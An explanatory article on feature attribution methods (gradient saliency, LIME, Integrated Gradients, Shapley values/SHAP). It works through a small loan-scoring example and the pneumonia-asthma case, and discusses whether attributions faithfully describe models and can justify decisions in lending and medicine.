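# Feature attributions as reasons for decisions: faithfulness, usefulness and actionability

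## What a feature attribution is and how it is computed

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, an attribution might assign three points of that rating to overdue payments and two to a short credit history. Dozens of methods produce such lists. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are among the best known, and they rest on different ideas of what it means for an input to contribute.

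A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a number. The items in the description are called features, such as the length of a credit history, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues, describes how lenders build and use such a model. A lender gathers the records of past customers and marks each with a 1 if the customer defaulted within some period and a 0 if not. A learning algorithm then trains the model by adjusting the function until its outputs fit those records well. The trained model estimates each new applicant's probability of default, and the lender declines applicants whose probability is above a threshold, though a member of staff may make the final decision.

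Attribution methods often explain the score that a model converts into a probability, rather than the probability itself. For credit, Nair and colleagues prefer the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of default. A log-odds of 0 means that default and repayment are equally likely, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. Image classifiers compute a comparable raw score for each class, then convert these scores into probabilities.

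In some models, each feature's contribution can be read directly from the formula. If the score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_dx_d$, each feature contributes its weight times the difference in its value to the difference between two applicants' scores. Many models do not have this form. A neural network can have millions of weights, and a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. For such models, a separate procedure can compute a post-hoc explanation from the model's outputs or slopes after training, without changing the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as one narrow kind of explanation, alongside rules, similar examples and descriptions of changes that would have altered the output. In their notation, an attribution is a vector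 $\phi(f,x)$ with one number per feature. It is local because it describes the model $f$ at the single input $x$.

Lending is one of the main areas where people now encounter such scores. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed using attribution to choose those reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies the same kind of score to gradient-boosted models, which are ensembles of decision trees built one after another. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed professional fraud analysts a screen with the model's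 risk score, a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons derived from the chart. They call Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, count SHAP among the most common measures of feature importance in industry and research. Shanklin and colleagues also describe a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who looks for the misleading feature behind a model's error. Medical researchers have applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues record in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Financial supervisors also have an interest in explainability. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from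 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, treats it as essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust.

### A loan application and its baseline

Shanklin and colleagues give a small example that is easy to compute by hand. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency, meaning overdue payments, adds 3 on its own. Recent inquiries, meaning requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit file, add 2.5. Let $h$, $u$, $d$ and $q$ stand for short history, high credit use, delinquency and inquiries, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). One formula that reproduces these increments is

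$$f(h,u,d,q) = 4hu + 3d + 2.5q.$$

The applicant has a 1 on every feature and so a score of 9.5. A working model would add a constant to set the general level of risk, but the constant cancels when we compare two applicants. If the formula had only its last two terms, it would be a weighted sum and the attribution would be obvious. But the product $hu$ contributes 4 points that require both features, and the formula does not determine how to divide those points between them.

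Asking how much the delinquency contributed means asking what the score would have been without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people assign blame by comparing what happened with a case in which the cause is absent. A model usually cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so the analyst has to substitute a value. The baseline is the input that supplies these values. For an image, it may be an all-black picture. For a loan, it may be an approved applicant, and Nair and colleagues discuss several candidates: a profile with very favourable values, a profile at the median or another percentile, or the approvable profile nearest to the applicant. Other analysts use the average of the training data, or use many past cases as baselines and average the results.

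In the loan example, the baseline is an applicant with a 0 on every feature, whose score is 0, so the quantity to divide up is $9.5 - 0 = 9.5$. A different baseline gives a different division. Suppose the bank compared the applicant with an approved customer who also made high use of credit but had none of the other three problems. That customer's score is also 0. Since both make high use of credit, credit use explains none of the gap, and a method that compares the two would attribute the full 4 points to the short history.

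### The gradient

The gradient method uses no baseline. It measures how steeply the score rises or falls at the input itself when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. Their starting point was the weighted sum, where the size of a weight shows the importance of a pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

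$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. The entries of $w$ are the slopes, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel and drew the result as a picture, the saliency map. A bright spot marks a pixel where, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it, a small change would most change the prediction. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to find out how to adjust the weights.

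For the loan formula, the slopes are $4u$ for short history, $4h$ for credit use, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. At the applicant, where every feature equals 1, they are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value, as analysts do with the weights of a linear model, but this leaves the scores unchanged here because every value is 1. At the baseline the slopes would be 0, 0, 3 and 2.5, because a slightly shorter history makes no difference to someone who uses no credit. The slope is strictly local, meaning it describes the formula only at the point where it is computed, and it can change a good deal between applicants.

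### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also approximates the model by a weighted sum, but it fits the sum to the model's outputs on many altered inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

The procedure has four steps:

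1. The analyst describes the input by parts that can be on or off. In a text these are the words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. To switch off a patch, LIME paints it grey.
2. LIME generates altered copies of the input by switching off random selections of parts, and runs the model on each copy.
3. Each copy receives a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, according to $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. The number $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
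4. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, usually with a cap on the number of parts that may appear in it. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the illness. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

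For the loan, "off" can mean the baseline value 0, which leaves sixteen combinations of features. Suppose that LIME uses each combination once, counts the features switched off as the squared distance and has no cap on the number of coefficients. Delinquency and inquiries then receive exactly 3 and 2.5 at any kernel width. Short history and credit use each receive

$$\frac{4}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

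With a very wide kernel, all sixteen combinations count nearly equally and this comes to 2. At $\sigma = 1$ it is about 2.9, just below delinquency, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ it is about 3.9, well above it. As the kernel narrows further, it approaches 4, because the fit then depends almost entirely on the applicant and the copies with one feature switched off. Switching off either the history or the credit use removes all 4 points.

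### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients for neural networks. It uses slopes, as the gradient method does, but takes them along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Imagine the baseline applicant changing gradually into the actual one, with all four features rising together from 0 to 1. At each point on this straight line the method records the slope of the score for each feature. It then averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

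$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way already covered and the integral does the averaging.

In the loan example every feature equals $\alpha$ at the point $\alpha$. The slope for short history is $4u$, which on this line is $4\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_h = (1-0)\int_0^1 4\alpha\,d\alpha = 2.$$

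Credit use gets 2 by the same calculation. The slopes for delinquency and inquiries are constant, and their scores are 3 and 2.5.

The four scores add up to 9.5, the gap between the applicant and the baseline. This holds for every model that is smooth enough for the integral to make sense, because adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change in height. The property has the name completeness:

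$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the baseline is a collection of cases, as in the general definition of Bilodeau and colleagues, the average output over the collection replaces $f(x')$. Completeness lets a reader treat the scores as shares of a whole, in the units of the prediction. The gradient does not satisfy completeness, since its scores in the loan example add up to 13.5.

For a real network, nobody can solve the integral by hand, so a program approximates it by adding up slopes at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. With 20 equal steps on the loan formula, and the slope taken at the end of each step, short history and credit use each get an attribution of 2.1, and all the attributions add up to 9.7. This total exceeds the known gap by 0.2 because of approximation error, and the excess shrinks to about 0.013 with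 300 steps.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players can share what they gain or spend together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for calculating them in 1953. To apply it to a model, we treat the features as players and the prediction as the total they produce.

Nair and colleagues compute how much the score changes when one feature moves from the approved applicant's value to the declined applicant's value. With two features, the change depends on the value of the other feature, so they compute it for both of that feature's values and take the mean. For short history, the change is 4 if credit use is high and 0 if it is not, so the mean is 2.

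With more features there are more settings to average over. The Shapley method starts from the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. Four features have 24 orders. Switching short history adds 4 in the twelve orders where credit use comes before it and nothing in the other twelve, so its average is again 2. Credit use gets 2 for the same reason. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order.

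Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the equivalent formula, which runs over groups of features instead of orders. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the group $S$ count as present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

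The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the group $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the loan example, the bracket for short history is 0 unless the group contains credit use, which leaves four groups. Credit use alone, credit use with delinquency, and credit use with inquiries each have a weight of 1/12, and credit use with both has a weight of 1/4. These weights sum to 1/2, and the bracket is 4 for each group, so the value of short history is 2.

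The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. In what Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, absent features take their baseline values, $v(S) = f(x_S; x'_{N\setminus S})$. The loan scores above were computed this way. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), instead starts from the model's average prediction and fills in absent features from data. Different ways of filling them in can give different scores. All these methods satisfy completeness, each measured from its own starting point. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and the game-theory literature calls it efficiency.

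An exact calculation needs the model's output for every group of features, which is 16 outputs for the loan and more than a billion for a model with 30 features. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of orders, or exploit the structure of a particular type of model, such as a tree ensemble. Another method, Kernel SHAP, is based on LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that if LIME's distance weights are replaced with a particular set of weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. For four features, a combination with one or three features switched on gets a weight of 1/4, and one with two gets 1/8. The combinations with all features off or all on get infinite weight, so that the fitted line has to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. Fraud systems have to respond within milliseconds, which is too little time to run a new regression for every transaction,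 so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to produce the Shapley values in one step.

### The four scores compared

| Feature | Gradient at the applicant | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history ($h$) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| High credit use ($u$) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Delinquency ($d$) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries ($q$) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 13.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

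The gradient ranks short history and high credit use joint first, ahead of delinquency and inquiries. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values rank delinquency first, inquiries second and the other two joint last. If the bank reported the two features with the highest scores, the gradient's list would have no feature in common with the list from the other two methods. All three sets of scores are calculated correctly for the same model and applicant. The gradient counts the 4 joint points in full for both short history and high credit use, since a small improvement in either would lower the model's score at a rate of 4. The other two methods' scores must add up to 9.5, and they split the joint points equally between the two features.

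Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, proved that they coincide whenever the model is a sum of single-feature terms and plain products of different features, as the loan formula is. The term $4hu$ shows why. Its slope for short history rises evenly from 0 to 4 on the path from baseline to applicant. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path, while the Shapley value averages only the slopes at the two ends. Because the rise is even, both averages are 2.

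If we replace $4hu$ with $4hu^2$, the methods no longer agree. The new formula gives the same output as the old one for all sixteen combinations of zeros and ones, so it fits the increments of Shanklin and colleagues equally well. The Shapley values depend only on those combinations, so they remain 2 and 2. The slope for short history now rises slowly at first and then steeply. Its average along the line is 4/3, and Integrated Gradients assigns 4/3 to short history and 8/3 to credit use. The gradient at the applicant becomes 4 and 8. Methods that use slopes thus depend on how the model behaves between the values that occur in the data, even if every real applicant has a 0 or 1. They also require a model with useful slopes. The output of a tree ensemble moves in steps and is flat in between, so Feng and colleagues recommend Baseline Shapley as the more widely applicable of the two for tabular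 data.

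## From an explanation of a prediction to a reason for acting

The scores for the loan applicant explain why the model's output was 9.5 and not 0. A loan officer who reads them still has to decide what to do, such as refuse the loan, check the file for errors or advise the applicant to pay off a debt. The word "reason" can mean either what explains an output or action, or what supports a decision. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she misread the forecast and expects rain. Her belief explains what she did, but on a dry day it does not count in favour of carrying an umbrella. Philosophers of action call a fact that counts in favour of an act a normative reason. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acted, whether or not it was true.

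At best, a feature attribution explains a model's output by listing the information that affected it and how much each piece contributed. The model does not evaluate whether this information justifies anything, so "the model's reasons" can only mean the inputs that made a difference. Whether those inputs also count in favour of refusing the loan depends on facts outside the model.

### The asthma example

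In the mid-1990s a large medical project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care they would have been at much higher risk.

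The project's neural networks predicted deaths most accurately, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error, but they worried that a network might contain similar errors that nobody could find by inspecting it. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk of death.

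Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model whose formula people can read. The model sums one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features to get the log-odds of death. Each patient's attribution comes directly from the formula, without a post-hoc procedure. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 to a patient's log-odds of death, and everything else about her gives log-odds of −2.2, a 10% risk. With asthma her log-odds are −2.7 and her predicted risk is about 6%. A hospital that admits patients above 8% would send her home because of her asthma. The score of −0.5 describes the model exactly, but it is not a reason to send her home, because the model predicts what happens to patients who receive the usual care, and for asthmatic patients this included intensive care.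 The hospital needs to know what would happen without that care. The score does give the doctor a reason to distrust the prediction, and it gives the developers a reason to repair the model, either by setting the asthma term to zero or by changing it so that asthma raises the risk.

The same term needs no repair when the model is used for a different decision. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers. Insurers want to forecast deaths under the care that patients will actually get, and asthmatic patients will continue to get intensive care.

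A surprising score is not always a fault. In a second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues found that 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk. Many of these patients come in once or twice a week for dialysis and receive their main care at those visits, so the score makes sense as a forecast of who will return. In both cases, judging the score requires knowledge of how hospitals treat patients, which the attribution does not contain.

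### Evidence about the case, evidence about the prediction, and advice

People use attributions in three ways, each of which needs different support. One is as evidence about the case. The readmission model predicted a 93% probability that one patient would return, and the six largest contributions came from drugs, including chemotherapy agents, steroids and a treatment for nausea. Together they added about 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. Caruana and colleagues took the list as a sign that the patient's cancer might not be responding to treatment. They made that inference themselves, because the model had learned only that high doses of these drugs are associated with readmission.

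All of this was already in the patient's record. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved a general result about such cases. Their example is a doctor who must decide on a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth some amount $\epsilon$ in between. The doctor should therefore order the biopsy when the probability of disease is above $\epsilon$. Let $s$ be the patient's true condition, $x$ the features, $\hat y$ the prediction and $z$ an explanation computed from those two. Then

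$$P(s \mid x, \hat y, z) = P(s \mid x, \hat y).$$

An ideal reasoner, who already knows how features and predictions relate to disease, would reach the same probability with or without the explanation, and so make the same choice. The explanation can help real doctors only where they fall short of this ideal, for instance by overlooking something in a long record.

An attribution can also be evidence about whether to rely on a particular prediction. Suppose a doctor would admit the asthmatic patient, but the model rates the patient's risk as low. Without an explanation, the doctor cannot tell whether the prediction reflects something she missed or is a mistake, so either choice is partly arbitrary. Some philosophers therefore argue that a person must see a system's reasons before she can be morally responsible for a decision made with its help. If the doctor can see the attribution score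 for asthma, she can check it against what she knows. She may find that the record is wrong and the patient has no asthma, or that the record is right but the model treats asthma as lowering the patient's risk.

A single number per feature limits what a loan officer can check. In ordinary reasoning, one fact may count against an option, while another matters only because it strengthens or cancels the first. In the loan example, short history and high credit use each have a Shapley value of 2, although neither has any effect without the other. An officer who sees only the two scores cannot tell that the features matter only in combination.

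The third use is as advice on what to change, which is easy to get wrong. In the pneumonia data, patients without a recorded blood urea nitrogen test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Skipping the test would lower a patient's predicted risk without changing her health. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues write that SHAP can help to show what a model is doing and to diagnose problems, but they warn against assuming that it also identifies the features decision makers should manipulate to change outcomes.

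### The argument from scores to action

Someone who treats an attribution as a reason for a decision relies, usually without spelling it out, on four premises:

1. The scores are accurate about the model.
2. The reader can infer from the scores the behaviour of the model on which the decision turns.
3. Another defensible attribution method, or another equally good model, would not give different reasons.
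4. Acting on the scores improves the decision or the outcome.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, whereas plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. The asthma score was faithful but implausible to a doctor. It satisfies premise 1, but premise 4 fails because a hospital that followed the score would have harmed patients.

Premise 2 can fail even when the attribution scores are correct. Suppose the bank approves applicants with a score below 6. The applicant has 9.5, and her high credit use has a Shapley value of 2. Using less credit would remove the whole joint effect of 4 points and bring her to 5.5, which is enough for approval. But she might infer from the Shapley value that it would only bring her down to 7.5, which is still too high.

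The loan example also puts premise 3 in doubt, since the two features with the highest gradients were not the two with the highest Shapley values. Changing the model can have a similar effect. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing features and retraining their model would change the curves for some of the remaining features, because the features are correlated.

Premise 4 covers two different benefits. An explanation is useful if having it improves a specified decision, such as whom to admit. It is actionable if the person concerned can change the features it names and doing so changes the outcome. A list of chemotherapy drugs may be useful to a doctor planning follow-up care even if it names nothing the patient should change.

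### Who accepts which premise

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, wrote that interpreting a model's output correctly creates appropriate trust, shows how to improve the model and supports understanding of the process being modelled. Their main theorem supports part of premise 3. It shows that among explanations that assign one score to each feature and add them up, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. But the theorem takes as given both the model and the way of filling in absent features. It does not rule out that an equally accurate model would yield different scores, and it does not concern decisions. Sundararajan and colleagues also defended Integrated Gradients by axioms, so their argument has the same gap. Lundberg also co-wrote the warning against reading SHAP scores as advice, which bears on premise 4.

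*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) disputes that Shapley values are mathematically justified as measures of feature importance and that they give people what they want from explanations. It argues that fixing the mathematical problems adds complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. If so, a bank or hospital cannot derive a reason for acting from the Shapley axioms without also making assumptions about how the world works.

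The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects premise 1 for post-hoc explanations. In 2019 she called for an end to their use because they can be "misleading and often wrong", and she favours models that people can read directly. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is readable in this way, so its scores automatically meet premise 1. But Caruana and colleagues caution that their models are still based on correlation, even though the models' explanations of their own predictions are accurate. Being able to read the pneumonia model made the asthma error easy to find but did not prevent it.

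Ulrike von Luxburg's group at the University of Tübingen concentrates on premise 2. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume that the explanation is correct and ask what a reader can learn from it. Many models fit the prediction alone. They call an explanation informative if the models that also fit the explanation form a less complex set. They prove that SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general, but become so if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. The group would therefore accept premise 2 if the developer also disclosed that the model is simple, or guaranteed that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

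Guo and colleagues start from premise 4. They value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, and they hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. One experiment they reanalysed supports the claim that it is not necessary. People judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and highlighting words according to LIME raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain nothing true about the model, so the improvement did not require premise 1, and the participants who saw them cannot have gained from learning the model's reasons. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely. An explanation can improve a decision without supplying a reason for it, so testing premise 4 alone will not show whether it supplied one.

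### The dispute over explanations for individual patients

In medicine the disagreement has centred on a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the article's argument and replies to it. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanation methods can help people understand how a system behaves in general. But they argue that the methods don't help with a single patient, because the user often cannot tell whether the explanation of that one prediction is sensible and falls back on unwarranted intuition. Babic and colleagues made a related criticism in *Science* the same year. They say post-hoc explanations create a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

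Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mainly to images. If a method highlights the region around a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels. But each feature in a health record has a clear meaning. A doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that is sensible for this patient, weigh it against other test results, and report a problem if many predictions look wrong.

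The asthma case partly supports this reply. "Asthma" has a clear meaning, and a doctor who saw it lower the predicted risk would object at once, but she would do so because the score contradicted what she knew. If the model had made an error that matched her expectations, the same display would have reassured her. Clear features make some errors visible, but a plausible explanation is still not evidence that the prediction is right.

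Other critics hold that medicine should rely on trials instead. Doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work even when nobody knows how they work, and these critics see no reason to demand more of a model. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials, and that attributions are generally not evidence about the effects of treatment. But they see a role for both, since an explanation can lead developers to discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins. In the pneumonia study, the model with the faulty asthma term was the most accurate on held-out patients of the five that Caruana and colleagues compared. These patients had received the same kind of care as those in the training data, so the test could not expose the error. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have exposed it, but only by sending asthmatic patients home.

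The exchange does not settle how much explanation a justified decision requires. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls the position that doctors may use medical AI only if it comes with explanations the "Explanation View". Cinà and colleagues defend a weaker position, that the need for explanation varies with the task. They suggest that software that speeds up scan reconstruction may need no explanation, while a tool that predicts complications may need one if doctors are to evaluate the reasons behind the risk.

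## What an attribution could be faithful to

The argument from scores to action starts from the premise that the scores are faithful to the model, but researchers do not always mean the same thing by faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they note that this process has no standard definition. It could mean the model's function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, or its internal computation, which is the series of steps from input to output. An attribution can describe the function exactly without describing any of the steps.

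### Why a convincing explanation may be false

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness and easy to mistake for it. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper that introduced SHAP among the works that do not separate the two clearly. They describe a program, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a sentence to justify each prediction. The sentences will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its prediction. If a judge reads such a sentence beside a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, she may rely on grounds that the model never used.

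A false explanation can improve decisions, as the random highlights did in the hotel-review experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the odd ones and make fewer mistakes, although none of the highlights would show what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject user performance as a test of faithfulness. They also reject human ratings, because a person would already have to understand the model to tell whether an explanation matched it. Comparing the explanation with the features an expert would have chosen also tests it against human judgment rather than the model, and would have marked the faithful asthma score as an error.

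Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that leaves several choices open, including what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim. Numerical tests of faithfulness differ on these choices. The first choice is whether the attribution should be faithful to the function the model computes or to its internal computation.

### Two circuits with the same function

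Suppose a bank sends an application for manual review when exactly one of two credit bureaus reports a bankruptcy, since the bureaus' records ought to agree. Let $a$ be 1 if the first bureau reports a bankruptcy and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the same for the second bureau. One circuit works out whether either bureau reports a bankruptcy and subtracts 1 if both do:

$$(a+b-ab) - ab.$$

Another circuit checks for a report from the first bureau alone, checks for a report from the second bureau alone, and adds the results:

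$$a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

Both expressions simplify to $a+b-2ab$, so the circuits agree on every input, including the fractional values that Integrated Gradients passes through.

The output is 0 for an applicant with a bankruptcy on both records and for a baseline applicant with none. In the Shapley calculation, whichever report comes first raises the output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so each feature's average is 0. Integrated Gradients also gives both features 0, because each slope falls evenly from 1 to −1 along the path. These scores are the same for the two circuits.

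The circuits still differ in what happens when an engineer changes the value of a step. The table shows the output for this applicant when one step is forced to 0.

| Circuit | Step | Normal value of the step | Output with the step forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Either bureau reports | 1 | −1 |
| First | Both bureaus report | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Only the first reports | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Only the second reports | 0 | 0 |

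In the first circuit, removing the "both" step would send this application to manual review. In the second circuit, removing either step would not change her outcome. Methods that attribute outputs to internal components intervene in this way on the units or connections of a neural network. They show where a change to the network would alter its behaviour, which scores for $a$ and $b$ cannot show.

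### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues formally required that attributions not depend on a network's internal steps. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, and an attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives such networks identical scores. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) contains an earlier version of the idea. Integrated Gradients meets the requirement because it uses only the slopes of the function the network computes, and Shapley values and LIME meet it because they use only the outputs.

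Some methods use the network's structure and fail. DeepLift passes credit backwards from the output, one layer at a time, in proportion to how much each value has changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues tested it on two small networks:

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big),$$
$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big).$$

The two networks compute the same function. They differ only in that $f$ subtracts 1 from $x_1$ after replacing negative values with 0, while $g$ subtracts it before. For the input $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$ and a baseline of zeros, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLift gives the same scores for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. Its scores differ because the value entering the last step rises from −1 to 1 in $f$, so only half of the rise reaches the output. In $g$, that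 value rises from 0 to 1, and all of the rise reaches the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the requirement because they consider it undesirable for an attribution to depend on the random numbers that training starts from. A network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so two different settings of the weights can produce the same function, and training may arrive at either one depending on those numbers. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without the requirement, scores may encode unimportant details of the model's structure.

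The requirement covers only models that agree on every input, a much stronger condition than equal accuracy. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not change classification performance, but the words that SHAP ranked highest in the penalised model were less able to reproduce the prediction on their own.

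Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on a version of implementation invariance. They call it the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is true by definition if "reasoning process" means the function a model computes, but if it means the steps the model takes to compute it, the two bankruptcy circuits are a counterexample.

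### Whether the internal steps matter to a decision

For most decisions about a single case, it seems to be enough for an attribution to be faithful to the function. A loan officer wants to know whether the application would have passed with a longer credit history, and a doctor wants to know whether the predicted risk would have been higher without asthma. Both answers depend only on the function. If a bank replaced its network with an equivalent one, every applicant would get the same result, so knowing which network was running could not improve a lending decision.

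An engineer who plans to alter the network, however, has to know which circuit she has, because forcing one step to 0 changed the result in the first bankruptcy circuit but not in the second. An auditor is interested in the function, but she may also want to see the steps because she can test only a limited number of inputs. If she finds a step that detects something irrelevant, she has a lead on how the model will behave on inputs she has not tried.

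The case is harder when someone objects to the steps of the computation themselves. Suppose two equivalent networks score applicants from their spending records, but only one does so by estimating each applicant's sex and using that estimate in the score. Anyone who judges lending by its results has no reason to prefer either network. Someone who thinks it wrong to decide on the basis of sex may object only to the network that estimates it, and she could not use Integrated Gradients or Shapley values to find out which one the bank uses.

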